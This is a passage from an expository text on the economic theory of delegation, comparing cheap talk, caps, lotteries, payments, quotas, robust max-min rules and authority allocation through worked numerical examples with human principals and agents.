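Suppose 40 percent of a bank's loan applicants are good. The bank gains 1 from a good loan and loses 1 from a bad one. Its loan officer has the same payoffs plus an extra 0.5 from each good loan. Only the officer sees each applicant's score s, which lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2s among good applicants and 2(1 − s) among bad ones. The bank would want to lend to applicants who score at least 0.6, but the officer recommends everyone who scores at least 0.5. Two thirds of those he recommends are good, so the bank does best to follow his advice. It gains 0.15 per applicant, compared with 0.16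 if it saw the scores itself. Letting the officer decide would also give 0.15, so the bank gains nothing by promising not to overrule him.

If his extra reward were above 5, he would recommend so many bad applicants that the bank would ignore him and refuse everyone. Delegating to him would then lose money, so in this model cheap talk is as good as delegation when the bank follows his recommendations and better when it ignores them.

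Garfagnini and colleagues find that talk is strictly better than delegation if the principal also has private information about the project. She can then weigh the agent's report against what she knows, which she cannot do once he has the decision. Talk is also better than a vote that requires both to agree.

*Informational control and organizational design* shows that a principal who can control what the agent learns may also prefer talk. In the standard example with b = 0.1, suppose the agent learns only which quarter of the range contains the state. He tells the truth because, as in the earlier example with four states, even the smallest lie would move the decision too far for him. The principal's expected loss is 1/192, or 0.0052, well below the 0.0087 under the best cap.

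A weaker commitment can also do better than full delegation. Li and Li (2013) consider a principal who commits only to a short list of actions and picks among them herself after hearing the report. Suppose b = 0.3 and she keeps only 0.34 and 0.66. The agent says "low" in states below 0.2 and "high" otherwise, and in each case she prefers the action he wants. Her loss is 0.058, against 0.090 under full delegation and 0.054 under the best cap. If she could choose any action on the same information, she would pick 0.1 after "low" and 0.6 after "high". Li and Li show that, in general, every action she keeps is tilted towards the agent's preference, which makes him more informative.

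### Choosing the action by lottery

The principal might do better than a cap by committing to a rule that makes her action partly random. When she can't use payments, this randomness is the closest substitute for a fine. An agent with squared losses dislikes a variable action, so she could attach more risk to the reports he is tempted to exaggerate.

In the standard example, lotteries don't help the principal because she dislikes the risk as much as the agent does. Kovac and Mylovanov (2009), in *Stochastic mechanisms in settings without monetary transfers*, extend this result to other distributions and biases, showing that the best rule involves no chance if losses are squared and the distribution and the agent's bias satisfy a regularity condition. An earlier version, *Stochastic Mechanisms In Settings Without Monetary Transfers* (2006), also gives an example in which lotteries bring the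 principal as close as she likes to the outcome she would get if she saw the state.

Lotteries can work that well if the agent minds large errors much more than the principal does. Suppose his loss is still the squared distance with b = 0.1, but hers is the plain distance. She promises to carry out his report r, except for a tiny chance of an action 100 above or below it. She sets that chance so that the variance of the action is 0.2r, which makes the chance one in 100,000 when r = 0.5. Exaggerating now adds just enough risk that he prefers to report truthfully, and her expected loss is 0.001. If her loss were squared as well, the same lotteries would give her an expected loss of 0.1, which is more than if she decided alone.

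The scheme works only if the principal can take actions far more extreme than any sensible choice, and would really carry them out. In most organizations neither condition holds. The case for lotteries is stronger when the principal doesn't know the agent's preferences, which needs a separate analysis.

### Paying for advice

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, let the principal pay the agent but not fine him. They measure payments in the same units as losses, so the figures below include what she pays.

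In the first case, the principal can commit to a payment schedule but not to an action. She can buy complete honesty by paying 2b(1 − θ) for a report of θ, which pays more for lower reports. The average payment is b, or 0.1 in the example with the small bias, which is more than the loss from deciding alone. Krishna and Morgan show that full honesty is never worth its price, even outside the standard example, because the principal could stop paying for it in the highest states, which would also reduce what she has to pay in all the lower ones.

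The best schedule in the standard example pays the agent for revealing the exact state only when the state is low, which covers at most a quarter of the range. At b = 0.1, the agent reveals the exact state when it is below 0.2, and his payment falls from 0.05 in state 0 to 0.01 in state 0.2. Above 0.2, he gets nothing and says only whether the state is below or above 0.4. Krishna and Morgan (2008) state more generally that the principal should never pay for imprecise information.

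If the receiver can commit to both the payment and the action, the best contract looks much like a cap. At b = 0.1, the agent gets his favourite action in states between 0.1 and 0.8, and the action is fixed at 0.9 in higher states. In states below 0.1, she pays him to accept an action somewhat lower than he would like.

| What the principal can commit to | Total cost at b = 0.1 | Total cost at b = 0.3 |
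|---|---|---|
| Payments only | 0.0247 | 0.0691 |
| Actions only (best cap) | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |
| Both | 0.0085 | 0.0495 |

Payments improve on cheap talk at both biases. But in this model, a principal gains much less from committing only to payments than from committing only to a cap, and payments alone beat full delegation only when b is above 0.244. Once she has a cap, being able to pay as well reduces her loss by about 2 percent at the small bias and 8 percent at the large one.

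### Paperwork as a price

A principal who can't fine an agent, such as an employer who can't fine an employee, can still make some choices tedious. Economists call this *money burning*, a burden on one party that brings no direct benefit to the other. The leading example in *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2017) is bureaucratic procedures. Ambrus and Egorov show that the best contract can include money burning even if the principal can also vary the agent's pay with his action, provided there are limits on that pay.

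Whether paperwork improves on a plain list depends on who bears the cost. Suppose that in the standard example with b = 0.1, forms and approvals cost the agent 0.2 times the action he picks. He then picks the action the principal wants in every state, so her loss is zero if she bears none of the cost. But his expected loss rises from 0.0027 under the best cap to 0.11, so an agent who is free to leave would probably demand something in return.

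If the waste reduces her payoff as much as his, it affects both of them as a more variable action would. The proof by Goltsman and colleagues then applies, and the plain cap remains the best rule. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives sufficient conditions for the best contract to include waste in a broader class of problems.

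## What if the agent's preferences or the odds are unknown?

The best cap in the standard example is 1 − b, so the principal has to know the bias to set it. If she allows everything up to 0.9 because she thinks b is 0.1, but it is really 0.3, she loses 0.0633 instead of 0.0540. She also has to know how likely each state is. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with b = 0.1 in which the state is either 0.5 or 1, with equal odds. If she allows only those two actions, she loses nothing. With the best cap she loses 0.005, and with the cap of 0.9 that suits a uniform distribution she loses 0.01.

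The principal could put a probability on every possibility and choose the rule with the lowest average loss, but that is hard when the unknown is the agent's whole set of preferences rather than a single number. *Max-min design* doesn't need these probabilities. For each rule, the principal works out the worst result consistent with what she knows, then picks the rule whose worst result is best.

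The resulting rules are often simple. A complicated rule usually relies on some detail, such as how the agent chooses between two actions he dislikes, and in the worst case the principal has that detail wrong.

### A grading curve for four students

A school wants the grades of four students to match their merits, which only the teacher observes. It knows that merits are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It doesn't know whether the teacher is generous, harsh or fond of middling grades, only that he cares at least as much about raising a grade when the student is better. Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, shows that the school gets its best guarantee by having the teacher rank the students. The school fixes the grades beforehand at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which are the average merits at each rank from weakest to best.

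The teacher has no reason to misreport the order of the students. Suppose he gives 0.8 to one student and 0.6 to a better one. Swapping the grades would raise the better student's grade by as much as it lowered the other's, and he values that gain at least as much as he minds the loss. A generous teacher would like to give everyone 0.8, but the curve fixes the number of high grades. He can decide only who gets them, and he agrees with the school about that. Every possible type of agent therefore acts as if it shared the principal's preferences, which Frankel calls *aligned delegation*.

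If the teacher is extremely generous or extremely harsh, the school does at least as well by fixing the set of grades itself as by letting the teacher choose between this set and a higher one in case the class is strong. The generous teacher would pick the higher set for every class and the harsh one would never pick it, so the school would learn nothing about merit from the choice.

If the school knows more about the teacher, it can leave him more freedom. Suppose his preferred grade is always merit plus a constant, though the constant may be of any size and either sign. Frankel proves that a budget is then best. The school fixes only the average grade, at 0.5, and the constant cancels out, as it did for the manager with several projects. Here is one class under both rules:

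| Merit | Grade under the ranking | Grade under the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.425 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.825 |

Averaged over all possible classes of four, the school loses 0.0333 per student with the ranking and 0.0208 with the budget, against 0.0833 if it gives everyone 0.5. The ranking provides 60 percent of the benefit of perfect knowledge, and the budget 75 percent. But the budget is a bad choice if the school has misjudged the teacher's preferences. A teacher who prefers to treat everyone alike can meet the budget by giving everyone 0.5, which uses none of his information, whereas under the ranking he would still put the students in the right order. For teachers who may compress or exaggerate differences between students, Frankel proposes fixing the spread of the grades as well as their average.

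Bonuses don't improve any of these guarantees. Some teachers would ignore the money, and others would grade only to earn it.

All this assumes that the teacher has the same preferences about every student. If he has a favourite, he can rank that student first and still satisfy the curve.

### Linking many decisions

Frankel builds on Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints* (2007), which showed that quotas can come close to the ideal outcome when there are many independent decisions of the same kind. A quota fixes how often each action or report may occur, based on the frequencies the principal expects. In a large class, the actual distribution of merit will be close to those frequencies, so a student's rank nearly reveals the student's merit. With N students, the loss under the ranking is 1/(6(N + 1)) per student. With nineteen or more students, this is less than the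 0.0087 lost under the best separate cap at a known bias of 0.1, and the school does not need to know the bias to achieve it.

Quotas work less well if the agent must act before he has seen every case. A supervisor who rates two employees one after the other can't compare them before rating the first. In Frankel's model, he gets a list of two ratings and must use each once. He gives the first employee the low rating if that employee's merit is below 0.5, and otherwise keeps it for the second. Half the time, then, the low rating goes to the first employee, whose merit in that case averages 0.25, and half the time it goes to the second, whose merit averages 0.5. The low rating should therefore be 0.375, and the high one 0.625. This captures 19 percent of the possible gain, compared with 33 percent when the supervisor sees both employees before rating either.

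A curve also depends on the school being right about the odds. In a class with merits of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, the four fixed grades produce an average loss of 0.169 per student, more than the 0.144 from giving everyone 0.5. In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) measure how sensitive quotas are to such mistakes. They also derive a limit on the errors a quota can make with finitely many decisions, and show that no other rule without payments can guarantee a lower limit.

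McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, prove that a principal who knows nothing about the odds, including how the states are related to each other, does best to treat each decision separately rather than link them, provided preferences are similar enough across decisions. The reason is clearest when preferences are identical. The four students might all be equally good, in which case the teacher would have only one fact to report, and no curve could beat applying the best rule for one student to each of them.

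A quota can also protect a principal who doesn't know how informative the evidence she receives will be. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) finds that a quota rule is optimal for a receiver who commits to a decision rule and wants to minimize her largest possible regret. Regret is how far she falls short of the best she could have done.

### Knowing only the agent's favourite action

Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, go back to a single decision, which may have several dimensions. The principal knows the odds and which action the agent likes best in each state. She doesn't know how he ranks the other actions, except that he always gains by moving straight towards his favourite.

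Suppose the principal bans every action between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent's favourite is 0.45. With squared losses he would take 0.4, but he might mind falling short so much more than overshooting that he would take 0.6. If she lifts the ban, he takes 0.45. If she prefers actions closer to her own ideal, she likes 0.45 at least as much as the worse of 0.4 and 0.6. Lifting the ban therefore never makes her worst case worse.

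Offering the timid adviser only 0.25 and 0.75 roughly halved the investor's loss, assuming he takes the nearer of the two. If she can't rely on that, he may take 0.75 in low states and 0.25 in high ones, and her loss could reach 0.271. If she lets him choose freely, her loss is 0.0408 however he weighs the alternatives.

The general argument, which Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025), in slides also titled *Robust Delegation*, set out, has three steps:

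1. Draw a straight line from the agent's favourite to a permitted action. If the line meets another permitted action on the way, he prefers that one. He might choose any action that nothing blocks in this way.
2. Now fill in the permitted set until it is *convex*, meaning that it contains every point on a line between two of its members. Every action he might choose from the filled set is an average of actions he might have chosen before.
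3. The principal never likes such an average less than the worst of the actions that go into it, so her worst case is at least as good in every state.

In one dimension, a convex set is an interval. The standard cap of 0.9 stays the same, because an agent who wants more than 0.9 chooses 0.9 whatever his other preferences are.

When a decision has two dimensions, a limit can do unexpected harm. Suppose a manager may change a product's price and quality. The state is a point at most 1 away from the present position, and every direction is equally likely. The manager wants to move all the way to that point, and head office wants to go 60 percent of the way. If he picks the allowed point closest to the state, and the state's distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, head office should let him move up to 0.43 in any direction.

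If it doesn't know his trade-offs, it should let him move the full distance, even though it never wants to move further than 0.6 itself. A manager who meets the limit has to give something up, and head office can't predict whether he will give up price or quality. He may end at a point on the boundary well to one side of where it wants to be. In general, if head office wants to go a share k of the way, the state is at distance ρ, and the limit is r, its loss can be as high as

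k²ρ² − (2k − 1)m², where m is the smaller of ρ and r.

The first term is the loss from forbidding any change. When k is above one half, every relaxation of the limit reduces the worst loss, so the manager should have full discretion. When k is below one half, every relaxation raises the worst loss, so the manager should have none. Alonso and colleagues also use this approach to derive a version of the ally principle, the idea that agents with closer preferences deserve more discretion.

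### Knowing only the average state

Jia reverses the assumptions. The principal knows the agent's preferences exactly but knows only the mean of the state's distribution. For b = 0.3 and a mean of 0.5, the table gives the principal's expected loss under three distributions with that mean, and under the worst one for each rule.

| Cap | State always 0.5 | State 0 or 1, equal odds | State uniform | Worst distribution |
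|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 |
| 0.75, the best fixed cap | 0.0625 | 0.0763 | 0.0547 | 0.0875 |
| 1 | 0.0900 | 0.0450 | 0.0720 | 0.0900 |
| 0.7 or 1, by coin toss | 0.0650 | 0.0675 | 0.0630 | 0.0825 |
| Jia's random cap | 0.0730 | 0.0673 | 0.0674 | 0.0730 |

A low cap does badly when the state is often extreme, and a high cap does badly when it stays in the middle. No single distribution is worst for both, so even a coin toss between caps of 0.7 and 1 guarantees the principal more than any fixed cap. The principal announces the cap after the toss, and the agent chooses freely below it.

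At these values, Jia's best lottery sets the cap at 1 half the time, at 0.5 about 9 percent of the time, and otherwise somewhere in between, with higher values more likely. The probabilities follow an exponential curve, chosen so that the principal's expected loss is linear in the state from 0.2 to 0.7 and the same line passes through her loss in state 1. Moving probability among those states without changing the mean then leaves her average loss the same, so an imaginary adversary who picks the distribution gains nothing by targeting a particular cap. Jia proves that no other rule has a better guarantee, as long as the mean is larger than the bias.

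The lottery is useful only against an adversary who knows its probabilities but not the result of the draw. Jia points out that if the principal has any definite belief about the distribution, some fixed cap does at least as well. Jia also concedes that literal lotteries over legal limits are uncommon.

If the principal doesn't even know the mean, the best rule has gaps again. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) find that the best rule always permits one low default action, bans a range just above it, and sometimes permits an interval beyond that, with randomly drawn ends. At b = 0.5, the default is 0.408 and the ban extends to 0.592. In state 0 the agent wants 0.5, and he stays at the default only because everything closer to 0.5 is banned. The largest expected loss in any state is 0.166, compared with 0.25 under the best fixed list. The gap works because this principal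 knows that the agent will take the permitted action nearest to the one he wants, which the principal in Alonso and colleagues' model can't count on. So whether caution favours an interval depends on what the principal is unsure about.

### What the guarantee costs

A max-min rule gives the worst case all the weight, however unlikely it is. Suppose most teachers have a bias of only 0.1. Letting such a teacher grade freely gives the school a loss of 0.01 per student, and the loss under the ranking of four is more than three times as large. If the remaining teachers have a bias of 0.5, their free grading gives a loss of 0.25 per student, and the ranking has the lower average loss only if they make up at least about a tenth of all teachers. A school with any record of its teachers' grading could probably judge whether that many are so biased.

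The random cap has a similar drawback. If the state is uniformly distributed, it loses 0.0674 at b = 0.3, a quarter more than the best cap for that distribution. At b = 0.1 the random cap barely improves the guarantee, from 0.0100 to 0.0099, and under the uniform distribution it loses 0.0097, compared with 0.0087 for a cap of 0.9.

*Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) suggests a compromise for a buyer who is unsure of a supplier's costs. The buyer first finds all the rules that share the best guarantee, then picks the one that does best if her guess about the world is right. The second step doesn't help with the randomized rules of He and colleagues, because all of those with the best guarantee give the same payoffs in every state.

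He and colleagues show that when the principal knows nothing about the odds and the agent's bias b is at most 1/2, no fixed list can guarantee a smaller loss than full delegation, which guarantees a loss of at most b². The ordinary cap at 1 − b gives the same guarantee, since the action is never further than b from what she wants. If her best guess is that the state is uniform, she can therefore keep that cap without raising her worst-case loss.

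## Can removing options make the agent gather more information?

In every case so far, the agent already knew the state. Often, though, he has to work to learn it, and the principal can't see how hard he works. The list of permitted actions then also affects how much the knowledge is worth to him.

Suppose the state is −1 or +1 with equal odds, and each party's loss is the squared distance between the action and the state. The agent therefore wants the same action as the principal in each state, but learning the state costs him k. If the list of permitted actions contains −1, 0 and +1, an uninformed agent takes 0 and loses 1. An informed agent matches the state and loses nothing, so learning reduces his loss by 1, not counting k.

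Now suppose the principal removes the middle action, 0. An agent who hasn't learned the state has to guess. Half the time he is wrong by 2 and loses 4, so his average loss is 2, and learning the state saves him 2. An agent with k = 1.5 therefore learns the state only if the middle action is missing.

| Agent's cost of learning | Principal's loss with 0 on the list | Principal's loss without 0 |
|---|---|---|
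| Below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 2 | 1 | 2 |

The ban doesn't hurt an informed agent, because 0 is never the right action. But if k is above 2, the agent stays uninformed even with the ban, and the principal's loss doubles. If she doesn't know k, the ban lowers her average loss only if k is more likely to be between 1 and 2 than above 2.

The improvement leaves the agent worse off. At k = 1.5 his total loss, including the cost of learning, rises from 1 to 1.5, so he may want compensation before he takes the job. The principal gains 1, which is enough to cover the agent's extra loss of 0.5.

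### Banning the safe choice

*The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay 2005) studies this problem for an agent who agrees with the principal about the right action in every state. In its opening example, a middle action is sometimes right. The example is equivalent to one with states −2, 0 and 2, which have probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. With all three actions available, an uninformed agent takes 0 and loses 3 on average, so learning the state reduces his average loss by 3. If action 0 is removed, an uninformed agent loses 7 on average and an informed one loses 1, so learning the state reduces the average loss by 6.

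When the cost of learning, k, is between 3 and 6, the ban makes the agent learn, and the principal's loss falls from 3 to 1. The agent's total loss rises from 3 to 1 + k, so he needs compensation of k − 2 to be no worse off. Since the principal gains only 2, they would agree to the ban only if k is below 4.

In Szalay's general model, the agent's effort sets the probability that he learns the state, and otherwise he learns nothing. For any distribution of the state, the best list contains every action except, possibly, those in a symmetric gap around the action that both parties prefer without information. An ignorant agent always wants the action in the middle of the gap, which an informed agent seldom wants. Banning actions outside the gap would not punish ignorance further, but would stop an informed agent from using what he knows.

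Suppose the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent is banned from choosing actions between 0.4 and 0.6. An uninformed agent has to move 0.1 away from 0.5, which adds 0.01 to his expected loss. The ban affects an informed agent in only a fifth of the states, and usually moves his action by less than 0.1, so his expected loss rises by just 0.0007. The ban therefore raises the value of learning the state from 0.0833 to 0.0927.

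Whether banning options helps the principal depends on how the agent's effort responds. An agent who cares little about the decision barely reacts to the ban, and his worse guesses hurt the principal. An agent who cares a great deal learns the state anyway. Szalay finds that restrictions help only between these extremes. In his main example of a cost function, with the state spread evenly over its range, a principal who owes the agent no compensation gains from a gap in the allowed options only if the agent would learn the state more than 63 percent of the time without it.

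The best gap can be small. In one of Szalay's examples, the state is uniform between −1 and 1, the agent cares about the decision as much as the principal does, and the principal has to compensate him. The best gap removes about 4.5 percent of the possible actions, and the agent's probability of learning the state rises only from 93.1 to 93.2 percent. If 99 percent of the probability is at the two ends of the range, the best gap removes about 17 percent of the actions. But with slightly more at the ends, it removes every action between them.

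Szalay applies the idea to a judge who must either convict or acquit, even if the evidence favors neither verdict. He also compares hiring committees in economics departments, which can reject a candidate, hold a preliminary interview or invite the candidate to visit, with those in political science, which can only reject or invite. The model gives a possible reason for such rules, but the examples don't show that anyone adopted them for that reason.

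If the agent responds to money, the principal can make middle actions expensive instead of banning them. Szalay mentions fund managers who agree to pay a large fine if they merely track the market index. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) also uses payments that depend on the action, to steer an intermediary whose costly investigation the principal can't observe.

### A slightly biased agent can be better than an unbiased one

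Szalay's gap bans the action that the principal and the agent both prefer when neither knows the state, so it hurts both of them whenever the agent fails to learn the state. Ball and Gao add a bias to Szalay's model and show that a small bias reduces this problem.

The table continues the example with a state uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It uses Szalay's cost function, scaled so that the agent learns the state with probability 0.8 under the gap.

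| Agent and permitted actions | Probability that he learns | Principal's loss if he doesn't | Principal's loss if he does | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, all actions | 0.76 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| No bias, nothing between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.0933 | 0.0007 | 0.0192 |
| Bias of 0.02, nothing between 0.42 and 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.0897 | 0.0011 | 0.0188 |

An ignorant agent with a bias of 0.02 prefers 0.52. The ban leaves him indifferent between 0.42 and 0.62, and the model assumes that he chooses 0.42, which the principal prefers. (She could ensure this by extending the ban slightly above 0.62.) His punishment for ignorance is the same as the unbiased agent's, so he tries just as hard to learn the state. But when he fails, his choice of 0.42 is closer than the unbiased agent's 0.4 to the 0.5 that she wants. That gain outweighs her loss from his bias when he learns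 the state. Without the gap, this agent would be worse for her than an unbiased one, with an expected loss of 0.0200.

The advantage is modest. In the standard example with this cost function, the best bias for the principal never exceeds about 0.045. When learning is fairly hard, the best bias is about 0.036, and hiring an agent with that bias lowers her expected loss by roughly 0.0007, or about 2 percent. Ball and Gao's result also depends on a real chance that the agent tries but learns little. Between agents with the same bias, the principal is always better off with one who finds learning easier.

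Ball and Gao also work out which list of allowed actions is best for a biased agent. In the standard example with a bias of up to 1/4, the best list always has a gap around the action he would choose without information, and a cap further up. The cap is higher than it would be for an agent who already knew the state, because being allowed to take high actions gives him another reason to learn. Szalay notes that Holmstrom had already observed that freedom to take extreme actions encourages learning.

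With a larger bias, permitting anything above the agent's initial favourite may hurt the principal more than the extra information helps her. The best list can then be an interval with no gap that ends between the principal's initial favourite and the agent's. Above a bias of about 0.36, a list with a gap of the ordinary kind is never best.

The third possible form is an interval plus one isolated action that is too high for both parties in every state. Suppose the bias is 0.4 and the principal permits everything up to 0.5 and also 2.2. An uninformed agent takes 0.5. If he learns that the state is above 0.95, he wants more than 1.35, so he takes 2.2 because it is closer to what he wants than 0.5 is. Both parties would prefer 1.4 to 2.2, but if 1.4 were also permitted, he would choose it in many more states. The isolated action makes learning about fourteen times as valuable to him, but raises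 its value to only 0.0046.

In those high states the action is at least 1.2 above what the principal wants, and in this example she would lose more from that than she could gain from the agent's information. Ball and Gao constructed a case in which such a list is best, but in that case the agent rarely learns the state, and a tiny increase in the value of learning sharply raises his effort. They found no such case when they searched numerically with Szalay's cost function over the range they examined.

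### Keeping control can discourage effort

In these models the principal motivates the agent by removing some of his options, but she can also motivate him by giving up the right to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A boss who knows little about the options usually approves whatever her subordinate proposes, so he has real authority without formal authority.

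In their model, which experimenters later tested in the laboratory, nobody can describe the possible projects in advance, so the principal can't list them and can only choose who makes the final decision. Both parties may then investigate the projects at their own cost.

Suppose a company head and a manager each gain 1 from their own favourite project. They favour the same project with probability 0.8, and otherwise each gains nothing from the other's favourite. The head is informed half the time. If the manager investigates, he finds out everything.

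If the head makes the final decision, the manager's findings affect it only when she is uninformed, so investigating is worth 0.5 to him. If the manager makes the final decision, he also gets the outcome he prefers when she is informed and disagrees, which happens a tenth of the time, so investigating is worth 0.6 to him.

| Manager's cost of investigating | Head's expected gain if she keeps the last word | Head's expected gain if he has it |
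|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Above 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Giving up control helps the head only in the middle row, where it changes what the manager does. If he would investigate anyway, she loses 0.1 by giving up the chance to correct him.

She could also encourage him by knowing less. Suppose his cost is 0.55 and she takes on so many other duties that she is informed only 40 percent of the time. Investigating is then worth 0.6 to him, so he does it even though she keeps the final decision. Her expected gain is 0.88, better than under either arrangement when she was informed half the time. Aghion and Tirole argue that the best organizations are, in a sense, always overloaded. A head who is informed at least 80 percent of the time does best to keep control, since the agent serves her interests only 80 percent of the time.

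Delegation can also reduce effort. Suppose the manager has a pet project that he knows, without investigating, is worth 0.85 to him but would lose money for the head. If he makes the final decision, he can choose that project. Investigating would add only 0.15 to his payoff, less than the 0.55 of effort it takes, so he doesn't investigate. Aghion and Tirole point out that if both parties know about such a project in advance, the principal should rule it out, and delegation then raises effort again. Like the middle action in the first example, the pet project gives the agent a good enough payoff without investigating.

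Greater effort doesn't help the principal much if the agent investigates the wrong things. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2019) let an expert choose what to learn about his own ideal action and the decision maker's, which only partly agree. If he has full control, he learns what is best for himself and does it. If he can only advise, she discounts advice based on that kind of information, so he has a reason to learn things that are useful to both. Deimen and Szalay identify problems in which he does so, and in these, communication outperforms delegation. Dessein reached the opposite ranking, but he took the agent's information as given.

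### Effort that changes the state itself

An agent's hidden effort may improve the situation rather than his knowledge of it. *Delegation with Endogenous States* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, 2024) considers a manager who opens a new branch and then decides how many people to employ there. His hard work tends to bring in more customers. Both he and the chief executive want the number of staff to match the number of customers, but only the chief executive benefits from having more customers.

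Suppose effort e lowers the manager's payoff by e²/4 and makes the number of customers, in suitable units, uniform between e and 1 + e. If he is free to choose the staff level, he matches it to the number who turn up, so he gains nothing from effort and makes none. If the chief executive requires a staff of at least 1, the branch is overstaffed whenever it attracts fewer customers than that, so he works to make this less likely.

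His expected loss from overstaffing is (1 − e)³/3, which falls at the rate (1 − e)² as he works harder, while his cost rises at the rate e/2. He therefore chooses e = 0.5, where the two rates are equal. He then gets between 0.5 and 1.5 customers, and the expected loss from overstaffing is 0.042. The chief executive accepts that loss in return for an average of 0.5 more customers.

The shape of the best list depends on how effort affects the state. The list should have a floor if effort raises the state and a ceiling if effort lowers it. It should have both if effort brings the state closer to an ideal, as when a manager tries to recruit a balanced team. If effort makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely, as with an innovative project, the best list can have a gap in the middle. The gap discourages the manager from playing safe, even though the manager always learns the state. He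 et al. likewise distinguish gaps that strengthen incentives from those that work without any hidden effort.

More effort usually calls for tighter limits, but not always. In the branch example, a chief executive who wants e to be 2 or more must set the staffing herself. Gerardi and colleagues describe a case in which effort widens the range of possible states. The principal leaves the agent some discretion if she wants a little effort, has to dictate the action if she wants a moderate amount, and can give him discretion again if she wants a large amount.

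### When restriction backfires

Banning the middle action works because that action is a hedge, tolerable in every state but seldom the best. Many decisions have no such hedge. Suppose exactly one of three suppliers is suitable, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and choosing either of the others is equally bad. A manager who picks the first supplier without investigating is right half the time. If the firm bans that supplier, even a manager who learns which supplier is suitable can choose it only half the time.

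In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) study an agent who can choose what to find out as well as how much, at a cost that grows with the reduction in his uncertainty. They prove that in this more general setting the principal can never do better than permit every action. Banning the most likely action does make the agent learn more, but the principal loses more from its absence than she gains from the information.

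She can instead choose an agent who is less sure than she is. If she thinks one of two actions is right with probability 0.8, the best agent for her puts that probability at two thirds. He investigates more than an agent who shared her opinion would, but he still favors the same action. Ilinov and colleagues show that payments tied to particular actions could produce the same choices, but those payments would cost her money.

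Even a well-chosen ban fails if the agent expects the principal to lift it. In the first example, an agent who hasn't learned the state could admit this and ask for 0. If the principal agreed, both would lose 1 instead of 2. But if he expects her to agree, learning is again worth only 1 to him, and with k = 1.5 he stays ignorant. Szalay therefore limits his model to cases where the principal can't reconsider, such as a court bound by laws that nobody can rewrite for each trial, or won't because it would hurt her reputation.

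## What is gained by fixing the standard of proof in advance?

A court can fix in advance how much evidence it requires, as well as its possible verdicts. The principal then makes the decision herself and commits only to how she will respond to a test result, a score or a finding.

In the earlier example of the judge and the prosecutor, the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. Suppose she instead announces, before the prosecutor chooses an investigation, that she will convict only if the probability of guilt reaches p. She can see how he designs the investigation, so she knows how strong a finding of guilt is as evidence.

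The prosecutor's best investigation still incriminates every guilty defendant, and just enough innocent ones to lower the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty to exactly p. The judge's beliefs after the investigation must average 0.3, the prior probability of guilt, so she convicts with probability 0.3/p. A share 1 − p of the people she convicts are innocent, and she never acquits anyone guilty, so she errs with probability 0.3(1 − p)/p.

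| Standard p | Innocent defendants whom the investigation incriminates | Probability of conviction | Probability that the judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.30 | 1 |

A stricter standard does the judge no harm here, because the prosecutor can make the investigation as precise as he likes with no added burden. But she has to commit to it. Suppose she announces 0.9 and he brings evidence that puts the probability of guilt at 0.6. Convicting is then more likely to be right than acquitting, so she would rather convict. If he expects her to do so, he will bring evidence that puts the probability at only 0.5, and she is back in the first row. He will bring evidence that reaches 0.9 if he expects her to keep to the standard, and then she never has to acquit someone she thinks is probably guilty.

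### How much a committed judge can demand

Gao and Luo (2023), in *Robust Information Acquisition Design*, study a general version of this problem, motivated partly by courts and drug regulators. The principal's rule may depend on both the design of the investigation and its result. They show that she needs to consider only rules that lead the agent to reveal everything. If he chooses an investigation that reveals less, she takes the action he likes least given what it shows. His best alternative to revealing everything is then to reveal nothing. So she can achieve any outcome that he likes, on average, at least as much as revealing nothing and facing the action that is then worst for him.

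An acquittal is the worst verdict for the prosecutor, whether or not the defendant is guilty. No pattern of verdicts is therefore worse for him than acquitting everyone, so the judge can bring about any pattern she wants.

Committing to a placement rule in advance may not get a school authority the outcome it wants. Suppose a student is equally likely to be better at music or at mathematics. The authority wants to place him in the school for his better subject, but he always prefers the other school. Under a rule that did this, he would never get the school he prefers. If he takes an exam that reveals nothing about his talent, he gets it half the time, whichever school the authority picks. No commitment by the authority can therefore make him reveal his talent and accept the placement it wants.

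Gao and Luo are mainly interested in rules whose outcomes don't depend on what the parties believed at the start. In the judge's case, a standard of 1 has this property. With a standard of 0.9, an innocent defendant's risk of conviction rises from 5 percent to 11 percent when the initial probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

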